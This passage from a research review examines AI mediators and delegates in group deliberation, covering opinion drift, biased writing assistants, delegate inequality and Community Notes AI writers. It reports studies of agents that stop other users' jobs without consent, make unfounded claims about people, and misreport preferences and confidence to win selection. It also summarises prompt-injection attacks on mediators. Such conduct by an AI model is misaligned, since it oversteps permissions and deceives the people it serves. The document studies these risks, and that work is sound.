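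Small shifts can grow when people keep reading one another through the same AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having the AI turn an opinion *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and *m* is how much of the original survives. Each person then combines their own starting opinion, with weight *λ*, and what other people now appear to think, with weight 1 − *λ*. In the simplest case, everyone is equally stubborn and listens equally to everyone else, and the average opinion settles at

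*x*\* = [*λx*₀ + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)*ν*] / [1 − (1 − *λ*)*m*].

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.2. One round of rewriting moves the average text by only 0.03, but the average opinion eventually settles at about 0.586, a shift nearly three times as large. These figures are invented. Because the effect depends on repeated exchange, it would be much smaller in a session where people write privately to a mediator once or twice.

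A mediator can also lose opinions when it summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Another model, trained on 3,600 human judgements, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought their view differed, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the AI question.

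The researchers then used software to identify minorities a second way, as the people whose opinions were least like the others. These minorities also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, while random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in a minority had expressed common but uncertain views. People with rare arguments, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, often didn't know how unusual their arguments were.

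Some of this may be fair. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and a proportional one would give a rare argument little space. The scoring model may also give low scores to vague opinions whatever the summary contains, since its scores for individual summaries had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's scores. The gaps are also small. Still, an association that wants a rare objection to reach its members can't rely on a summary to include it.

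Giving people a chance to object seems to help, as critiques did in Tessler and colleagues' experiments with the Habermas Machine. The order in which a model reads opinions may be less of a problem. The experiments found no meaningful effect of order, although Enríquez and colleagues cite the summary research as evidence that it matters.

Third, an AI that helps households write down their views can change those views before the mediator reads them. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch at Cornell, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

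In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. They biased an autocomplete tool on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people moved about half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept its suggestions, and most didn't notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warnings before or after writing made no difference, and that the suggestions shifted views more than ready-written arguments did.

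These experiments show what a biased assistant can do, but they don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are. They also cast doubt on two safeguards an association might rely on. A notice saying "this assistant may be biased" probably won't protect anyone, and asking people to confirm that a text reflects their view won't reveal whether the assistant has already changed that view. The association could instead have members write their opinions without help first and keep those versions for comparison.

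### How human moderators compare

People who run discussions influence them too. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports a 2007 test of this on 107 Yale students, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The students discussed their coursework requirements in 24 small groups and then voted, and the result bound the whole class. A graduate student moderated each group. Some moderators read three neutral statements during the discussion, while others read three statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

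In the groups with neutral moderators, 83% voted for three short papers and 17% for one short and one long paper. Moderators who favoured the short papers raised support for them by 14 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain because few students were left to persuade. Moderators who favoured the long paper raised support for it by about 20 points. In a second discussion, about exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by almost 20 points. The moderators complained that the script left them unable to influence anybody.

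Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, which Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied in 2006. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

These figures don't show that an AI is more neutral than a person. The Yale moderators openly took sides, while Gemini was instructed to stay neutral. The Yale figures also count votes, whereas the 5.5 points are a share of money. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators to compare Gemini with. Human moderators also lean in different directions, so some of their leanings cancel out across many groups, but the lean of a single AI running every discussion may not.

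A mediator can change a decision as much as an advocate can, even by enforcing a rule that treats everyone equally. At Yale, Spada and Vreeland also randomly gave some groups a rule that everyone must speak once before anyone speaks twice. In the first discussion, this rule moved votes towards the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no clear effect in the second, perhaps because the minority was tiny.

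People seem inclined to think of an AI as impartial. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments tended to see its statements as less biased than human mediators' statements. Ravi and colleagues interpret the results similarly.

Sætra worries that people who expect neutrality from a machine will examine its text less critically. He suggests testing whether they judge the same statement differently when they think an AI wrote it. A group could run this test on its own AI-written draft by telling half its members that a neighbour wrote it, then telling them the truth before the vote.

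### Who chooses the mediator's values

The company that trains a model is the first to influence how neutral it is. In its constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer political opinions. OpenAI similarly instructs its models, in its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, to take an objective point of view by default and not to pursue an agenda of their own.

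These rules mostly concern treating people equally and not sharing one's own views, both of which are useful in a mediator. But they don't guarantee that a rewritten opinion will keep its original meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues' models shifted the meaning even though they were explicitly told to preserve it.

Whoever writes the mediator's instructions can greatly change how it behaves. Anthropic allows businesses that build on Claude to alter its defaults on political topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a clear case of such influence on the social network X, where users can click "Explain this post" to have the AI model Grok add context to a post. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions, which would have been much harder if the company had not published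 them.

Instructions can promote a value without mentioning politics. In Parisi and colleagues' first experiment, the AI had a short prompt to move people towards consensus on exact percentages. That is fairly harmless when the subject is charities, but a minority that would rather keep the old bylaws has no interest in moving towards consensus on new ones. The summarising facilitator in the second experiment had a better instruction, which was to treat a stable, openly recognised disagreement as a successful result.

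Enríquez and colleagues warn that the values they want an AI to follow in a deliberation, such as equal voice and mutual respect, may conflict with what people reward, because people also like agreement and validation. Companies commonly train models on people's preferences. Parisi and colleagues' results suggest that such training could go wrong, because their participants preferred facilitators that made discussions feel more inclusive without making them so.

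The remaining option is the group itself, which can't retrain a model but can write its instructions, choose the rule for selecting among drafts, and decide whether unresolved disagreement is an acceptable result. Giving the group these choices answers Stulberg's question about who authorised the mediator, but it doesn't make the mediator neutral. A majority could approve instructions that suit the majority, and members may not foresee the effects of a harmless-looking sentence in them. Members would need to see the instructions at work before approving them.

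### Testing a mediator before using it

The cheapest test is to swap the labels on the groups and see whether the draft changes. Suppose that equal numbers of long-standing members and newcomers disagree about rentals, and give equally good reasons. The association first tells the mediator that the long-standing members want a cap of 30 nights and the newcomers want 90, and notes the cap it proposes, *c*₁. It then swaps the two labels, changes nothing else, and notes the new cap, *c*₂. Two kinds of lean can then be separated:

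lean towards long-standing members = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / 2

lean towards fewer nights = 60 − (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / 2.

If the mediator proposes 50 nights and then 70, it favours the long-standing members by ten nights, whichever position they hold. If it proposes 50 both times, it treats the two groups alike but favours fewer rentals by ten nights. The association should repeat each version several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. For clauses without numbers, people who haven't seen the labels can judge which side a draft favours.

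The second formula assumes that the midpoint of 60 is neutral, which the members might dispute. The first doesn't need that assumption, so a large difference after swapping labels is hard to justify. A test also needs realistic inputs. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* describes one possible source, a set of 3,916 writing requests called IssueBench. The requests are based on what real users ask for, and a tester can insert different issues into them.

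The association should then repeat the test with a different model and with slightly different instructions. If the draft changes a lot, the choice of model or instructions is determining something the members should decide. If it doesn't change, that is only mildly reassuring, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way.

Testing whether a model is neutral requires checking its drafts as well as asking for its opinion. Across models and topics, the models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the way they changed people's posts (*r* = 0.41). The models spoke favourably about atheism, for example, but their edits made posts less favourable to it.

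Researchers can detect a bias that all models share only by comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, which studied a citizens' parliament with 671 recruits and compared automated moderation online with human moderation online and face to face. A test of neutrality would add groups with no moderator, assign people to all the conditions at random, and record their opinions before they start.

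An association of 150 households is too small for this trial. It could form only 30 groups of five, with 15 in each of two conditions. If the caps that groups choose have a standard deviation of 15 nights, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5.5 nights, so the trial would reliably detect only a shift of 15 nights or more. A developer that supplies mediators to hundreds of associations could run a much larger trial, and each association could do the label test itself.

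Even a clear difference from unmediated groups wouldn't prove that the mediator was unfair, because those groups may have let their loudest members decide. The developer could help separate the two explanations by also testing groups that have no AI but follow the Yale rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice. If their decisions matched those of the mediated groups, the mediator's effect would probably come from giving everyone a turn. Otherwise, the developer would have to look for the cause in the model or its instructions.

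## One shared mediator or a delegate for each person

When one AI mediator drafts for a whole group, any bias it has reaches every member through the same text. A group could avoid depending on a single drafter by giving each person an AI delegate and letting the delegates write and rank the proposals. Research on this choice is recent and mostly based on simulations, and the results for writing a group statement differ from those for sharing a resource.

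### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and colleagues compared the two arrangements using ten deliberations from Habermolt, the website where AI delegates write and rank group statements. For each deliberation, they obtained one statement from each of ten methods, which differed in who wrote the candidate statements and who chose among them. Two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the chosen statements on two measures.

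To measure representativeness, the researchers had a judge read one delegate's opinion and its memory of its user, then pick the better of two statements for that user. One statement came from the method under test, and the other was a baseline that a model wrote in a single call. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs where it picked the same statement both times. The score is the share of these comparisons that the method won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

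The actionability scale runs from 1 to 5. A statement that only names a value, such as "We must prioritise ethical AI", scores 1. A statement scores 3 if it names a specific action but leaves out something important, such as a deadline, and 5 if it reads like legislation.

| Who writes the candidates | Who chooses | Representativeness (GPT, Claude) | Actionability (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
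| One model, a single text (baseline) | No choice | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | No choice | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model, told to find a strongly held position | No choice | 0.42, 0.71 | 1.7, 1.1 |
| Delegates, on the live site | Delegates, by the Schulze method | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Delegates, on the live site | Delegates, by a Bradley–Terry model | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
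| One model, 15 varied candidates | Delegates | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |
| One model, 15 strongly held positions | Delegates | 0.14, 0.23 | 1.9, 1.3 |
| Delegates, each from its user's viewpoint | Delegates | 0.20, 0.37 | 1.8, 1.5 |
| Delegates, each from its user's viewpoint | A model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23, 0.42 | 1.9, 1.3 |
| Delegates, each from its user's viewpoint | A model picks the most contentious | 0.13, 0.11 | 1.9, 1.2 |

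Habermolt's own method was the most representative, and a single call with an instruction to be specific was the most actionable. Low and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. A statement that everyone recognises has to stay close to what they already share, which makes it general. Most of the association's 150 households would accept "Rentals should respect the neighbours", but some of them would not support a cap of 60 nights with a fine for exceeding it.

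The size of the trade-off depends on which model judges the statements. Claude rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's (0.87 against 0.93), while GPT rated them much less representative (0.26 against 0.62). If Claude's ratings are accurate, a group loses very little representativeness by having one model write a specific text.

The scores also don't show that delegates make better authors than a central model. In the eighth row, delegates wrote and ranked the candidates, and their statements did about as badly as the centrally written ones. Different instructions are a more likely explanation. Habermolt tells its delegates to look for common ground. The researchers told the central model to write 15 candidates that would appeal to different coalitions, and told the delegates in the eighth row not to give up their user's viewpoint for bland common ground. The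 live statements also came from weeks of activity, while the others came from a single run. None of the ten methods has a mediator write several common-ground drafts and revise them after criticism, as the Habermas Machine does.

Finally, the judges compared the statements with opinions that delegates had written. Those opinions resemble each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic do, so a statement could represent the delegates well but their users badly.

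### When delegates share a resource

Separate delegates did much worse than a single agent in a study of shared resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a "coordinator", one agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with simulated users and up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

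| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–16 researchers share a night's computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Four programmers want fixes merged before a deadline | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
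| 4–16 people place a group order or booking | The result honours one person's special request | About twice the team's rate | – |

As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen in the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47–67% of runs. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about a person.

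More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they could use only shared notes and the calendar, and 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages.

Some of these problems were easy to fix. Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 clinic team from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is above the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator didn't have those instructions. In the group orders, the researchers reran the Opus 5 failures with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

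These results apply only partly to writing bylaws. Paliskara and colleagues could score the outcomes because they had fixed the value of each job in advance, and nobody can do that for a rental clause. Their coordinator also decides, whereas a mediator only drafts. Most importantly, the teams had no rule for combining their users' wishes, such as the vote that Habermolt's delegates have, so whichever agent checked out first settled the order. The association should expect similar trouble if 150 agents can all edit one live draft, but less if they only submit and rank finished texts.

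Delegates can also benefit a group. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people, in groups of three, trade coloured chips that each person valued differently. In one game they could ask an AI for recommendations, in another for feedback on their own offers, and in a third they could let it trade for them. Only access to a delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, and players who weren't using one gained 21.6% more because they received better offers. People tended to override or weaken the AI's advice when they made the final decision. Even so, 44% liked the adviser best, while only 19% preferred the delegate.

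The chip game is an easy case for delegates because each trade needs the consent of only two people and both can gain from it, whereas a bylaw binds everyone, including those who voted against it. The experiment also didn't compare delegates with a shared mediator.

### What goes wrong when one agent serves many people

Companies mostly train language models to serve one user at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on serving several users at once. When users' requests conflicted, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out the right ones fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. The best model at scheduling meetings found a time that met everyone's stated constraints in 80% of cases, and most models did worse when people revealed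 their availability gradually.

The models in these tests could settle conflicts by rank, for example by following a chief executive over an engineer. Members of an association are equals, so a mediator needs some other rule.

A leak matters more from a mediator than from a delegate, which has private information about only one household. A mediator that has interviewed all 150 households could reveal who is behind on the mortgage and who would secretly accept 90 nights.

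### Whether a weaker delegate gets a worse deal

A shared mediator at least gives everyone the same model. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways delegates can be unequally distributed: whether a person has one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run.

The clearest evidence on delegate quality comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy, and agents then haggled for them without further instructions. The company ran four copies of the market, and participants later exchanged the goods traded in one of them. In two copies, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

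People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. The participants were a small group of volunteers from one company, but the results suggest that an association couldn't rely on complaints to reveal unequal delegates.

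Other studies suggest that a stronger model doesn't always win. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) estimates that a weak buying agent costs its user only about 2% of the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models create more total value, but how the two sides divide it depends strongly on which company made the model, sometimes more than on capability. An association therefore couldn't make its delegates equal just by matching their test scores.

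Instructions to agents may matter less in a market than in a group. Once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations of groups dividing a budget, stubborn agents did better. Perhaps this is because buyers can leave a stubborn seller for another one, while members of a group have to settle with one another.

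People who send a delegate may also get a worse deal because of what others think of it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human in the same groups, even when the label said they were acting for a person. The gap was wider when most players had a human label. A household that sends a delegate to bargain with neighbours who attend in person could face the same penalty, although real AI agents may bargain differently from the players in that experiment.

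All these studies concern bargaining. In a vote, a ballot from Haiku counts as much as one from Opus, so a weak delegate probably disadvantages its user less than it would in bargaining. It may still misjudge the options or write candidate proposals that nobody supports.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: guaranteeing everyone a basic service, and letting agents deal only with others of similar capability. The association can't use the second, because all its delegates have to take part in the same decision. It could give every household the same model, but the delegates would then tend to make the same errors, which removes much of the reason to prefer them to a single mediator.

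### Which design is easier to game

How much a member can gain by exaggerating depends on how the mediator combines members' views. Suppose five households want caps of 30, 30, 60, 60 and 90 rental nights. A mediator that proposes the average would propose 54. If the household that wants 90 claims to want 190, the average rises to 74, but the median stays at 60. Briman and colleagues' mediator works with averages, and they leave the problem of members misreporting their preferences to later research.

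A language model that reads people's prose has no such formula, so the effect of exaggerating is harder to predict. The mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' study tended to disregard outlying critiques. This would make exaggeration less effective, but it would also shut out honest members with unusual views.

Members can also submit text designed to control the mediator rather than inform it, a tactic called prompt injection. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. How well the attacks worked depended on how opinion was divided and on the style of argument. The paper also tested a defence that screens the input, turns free text into a structured record of positions, and trains the model further to resist manipulation.

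*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes flagging anyone who submits far faster than other participants, to stop people from flooding a mediator with text. For an association that knows its members, it would be simpler to allow each household one submission of limited length. The paper separately proposes checking whether each person's contributions are consistent from one round to the next, to catch people who game the record of who contributed what. That check could also flag people who have honestly changed their minds.

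With delegates, the greater danger is that an agent writes to win instead of to represent its user. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how agents respond to an incentive to win by changing their payoffs while keeping their evidence and initial confidence in their answers the same. When the payoff depended on being selected, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved past the cut-off for selection.

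Agents can also lie about preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examined rules that assign people to places according to how they rank those places. Under the Boston mechanism, which can reward a false ranking, some agents misreported their preferences and got better places at others' expense. Under a more complicated rule, their false rankings often backfired.

Low and colleagues worried that Habermolt's delegates would write statements to win the vote, since the same agents write the candidate statements and vote on them. They concluded that their comparison doesn't support this worry. But the site instructs its delegates to find common ground, and the delegates gain nothing if their own statement wins. A user who runs an agent outside the platform can give it different instructions, and that agent can read everyone's opinions before it writes.

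A shared mediator is therefore more vulnerable to exaggeration and manipulative text, because fooling one model changes the draft that everyone receives. With delegates, strategic ranking is the greater risk. Shapiro and Talmon's limited guarantee against misreporting assumes that members don't know how others will vote, but a delegate that has read 149 opinions can search for a false ranking that helps its user, one that a busy person would never find. Delegates that read one another's statements are also vulnerable to manipulative text, but an attacker would have to sway many of them to change the result.

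### Delegates that report to a shared mediator

A group could combine the two designs by having delegates supply people's views and one mediator write the text. Jarrett and colleagues tested part of this by having their trained models write critiques for the Habermas Machine's mediator. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it was too severe. A trained model with 30 billion parameters kept this warning, while one with a billion parameters wrote only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances of the issue.

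A test based only on outcomes can miss such an omission. People would catch it if they were asked to approve their delegate's critique before the mediator reads it. Critiques are usually only a sentence or two long, so checking them should be quick.

In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams in which each user kept their own agent and a team lead was added, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise, much like a mediator without a vote. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every size. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, every version also beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight. This is the best evidence so far for a mixed design, but "value" had a fixed meaning there, whereas the association's members disagree about what a good rental clause would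 achieve. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out worked no better than trying again.

Low and colleagues suggest letting delegates choose a statement and then having a model make it more specific, so that the text is both representative and actionable. The rewrite might add a cap or a fine that no delegate had ranked, so the group would need to vote on it again. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* warns that trusting a model to pursue a stated goal when it writes can give the model a new form of agenda control. The paper proposes building the text under an explicit fairness rule instead, and delegates could supply the judgements the rule needs.

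To find out which design serves people best, researchers would have to let people judge the texts each design produces. They could recruit 200 groups of five and interview each person about a local question that the group disagrees on. The same model would write three texts for each group: one as a shared mediator that reads the interviews, one as five delegates that write and rank statements, and one as a shared mediator that drafts while five delegates criticise. All three designs would get the same instruction to look for common ground and the same number of rounds. Members would rank the three texts and the status quo without knowing how the texts were made, and someone who would have to enforce the rule would judge whether each text was clear enough to apply.

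Because every group would judge all three designs, differences between groups would not distort the comparison. If 60% of groups preferred one design to another, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The trial would need 1,000 people, fewer than a fifth of the number who took part in the Habermas Machine experiments.

Two variations would test the other weaknesses. In some groups, one member would have a weaker delegate, and researchers would check whether that member ranked the delegates' text lower than the others did. In others, one member would be paid to pull the text towards a secret target, which would show how far each design lets a determined person move it. The researchers would then need to repeat the trial with groups of 50 or more, because the teams in *Worse Together* became less active as they grew.

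## Rules and institutions proposed for AI mediators

One large system, Community Notes on the social network X, already lets AI write texts and leaves the decision to people. It adds short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and since September 2025 AI programs have been able to submit notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. Unlike bylaws, notes are not binding, but the system gives a good idea of what happens when AI can propose texts much faster than people can decide on them.

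### How an AI writer earns the right to propose

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) help administer the rules for AI writers that they describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer starts with practice notes that volunteers don't rate, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a test for abuse. A model trained on past ratings also predicts how helpful people would find each note. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of 65 accounts that began this test, 32 published notes and 19 were still active in 2026.

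After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its record over 14 days:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes.

The count leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If raters find 15 notes in 100 helpful and 5 unhelpful, and leave 80 undecided, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. A writer with a low hit rate therefore loses most of its right to propose notes, without anyone having to vote to remove it.

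AI writers are also limited to posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. New writers see only the roughly 430 posts a day that several users have asked about, while those with good records see up to 24,000.

### The cross-viewpoint rule

X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The software doesn't ask about their politics. It infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, by modelling the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

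rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a baseline, *i*ᵤ is how generously the person tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the note's slant matches the person's viewpoint. The remainder, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. If one side loves a note and the other hates it, slant explains the ratings and the score stays low, even when the side that loves it is so much bigger that a majority vote would have published the note.

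The drawback is that few notes appear on the most contested subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running an AI note writer before that year's US elections. After a false rumour that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the biggest posts. When she checked, raters had found about 2% of them helpful. About 87% of all notes never get enough ratings for a verdict either way.

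Her bot began writing about health to protect its hit rate, and did well with questions such as what causes body odour. A limit based on success pushes writers away from disputes. A mediator that a group rewards for getting texts adopted would have the same reason to stick to easy clauses.

### How well the AI notes do

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. An early analysis reported by the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator.

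Whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones depends on which notes are compared. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) counted all notes over seven months. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, added a third kind, Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. X's model Grok drafts these notes, volunteers rate them and suggest changes, and Grok revises them.

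| Study | Period | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Collaborative Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| De and colleagues | February – May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Much of the AI's lead in the first and last rows may come from its topics, because AI writers get posts that users have flagged, while people write about anything. On the flagged posts that Li and Bakker studied, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, the same rate as AI notes overall in the R Street count.

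Li and Bakker's AI note writer did worse than human writers partly because its notes came later. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's, and the scoring formula marks down notes with few ratings. But in individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters, a difference that an overall success rate would not show.

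Collaborative Notes come closest to the one-text method that Carter used at Camp David. De and colleagues found that suggestions improved the drafts, especially when they challenged the main claim. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments. These notes are mostly on posts that attract no other notes, and few people rate them, so the 1.8% isn't evidence that criticism makes a draft worse.

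### When the organiser is also the main author

The largest AI writer belongs to the Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of ratings. It uses fewer ratings because it predicts which notes will succeed and deletes those that get poor early ratings, sometimes after three. That month, it drafted notes on about 195,000 posts (counting a post again if it appeared on another list) and submitted notes on about 37,600. As with the Habermas Machine, most of the selection happens before anyone votes.

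Indicator objected that power over the notes had passed to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta found that power was even more concentrated, since X runs the six dominant AI writers. Miller and colleagues answer that their writer uses only the public tools and faces the same tests and limits as any other. X also publishes the rating formula and the data, and says its staff can't edit notes.

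These measures protect against favouritism, and raters can turn down any note. But the team that writes most of the successful notes also trains its writer on what raters have liked before, and it sets the admission tests, the limits and the formula, none of which raters can change.

Miller and colleagues also point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note have only AI notes, which they take as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. But some people may never have seen the post, or may have given up because an AI had already written a note. Still, the number of helpful notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year, and people still write notes where AI doesn't. No AI had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a helpful one.

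### AI summaries in government consultations

In citizen participation, governments mostly use AI to analyse what citizens write. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries in 2026. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* sorts them into nine uses. The most widespread are analysing contributions, answering questions through chatbots, and translation. Most of the projects are pilots or one-off efforts.

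The review is cautious about using AI for drafting. One of its chapters, the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, says that AI can help people who hold back because they find writing hard, but should not replace their own ideas. It treats AI as support for skilled staff and participants, and warns that its findings do not generalise beyond the cases it studied. The recommended guardrails include openness about where governments use AI and low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access.

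The review also identifies public doubt that governments will act on consultations, a problem that better summaries can't solve. In a 2023 survey across OECD countries, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) reports that an AI tool helped analyse written answers to a 2024 consultation in Cambridge, UK, and cut the time needed by about half. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that AI analysis helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, handle more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. In both cities, officials' understanding of residents' views depended partly on software.

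Weinberg gives an invented example of how a software summary can obscure a minority's concerns. Of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts them under "community impact". He would ban a tool from public use unless independent tests showed that it preserved dissenting and rare views about as well as human summarisers do. He would also show participants how the software had classified their comments, so that they could object.

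### Four proposed designs

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, proposes Democracy Levels to describe how much power a democratic process has. At level zero, one authority, such as an AI company, makes all the formal decisions. The level rises as that authority hands decisions over to the democratic process. The framework also includes qualities for judging the process, a tool for deciding which level suits a decision, and a "system card" for recording the assessment.

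It is less suited to a cooperative, whose members already hold the formal power. The danger there is that power moves the other way, from members to whoever runs the mediator. The paper's definition of a democratic process is also open to dispute, because it requires equality among participants "at an essential stage". An equal vote on a text that only the mediator could shape would qualify if the essential stage is voting, but not if it is drafting.

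McKinney (2024), whom the OECD review cites, lists eleven uses of AI across the stages of a citizens' assembly, a panel of residents chosen by lot. An assembly can use such a list to accept AI for one task, such as translation, and refuse it for another, such as writing recommendations.

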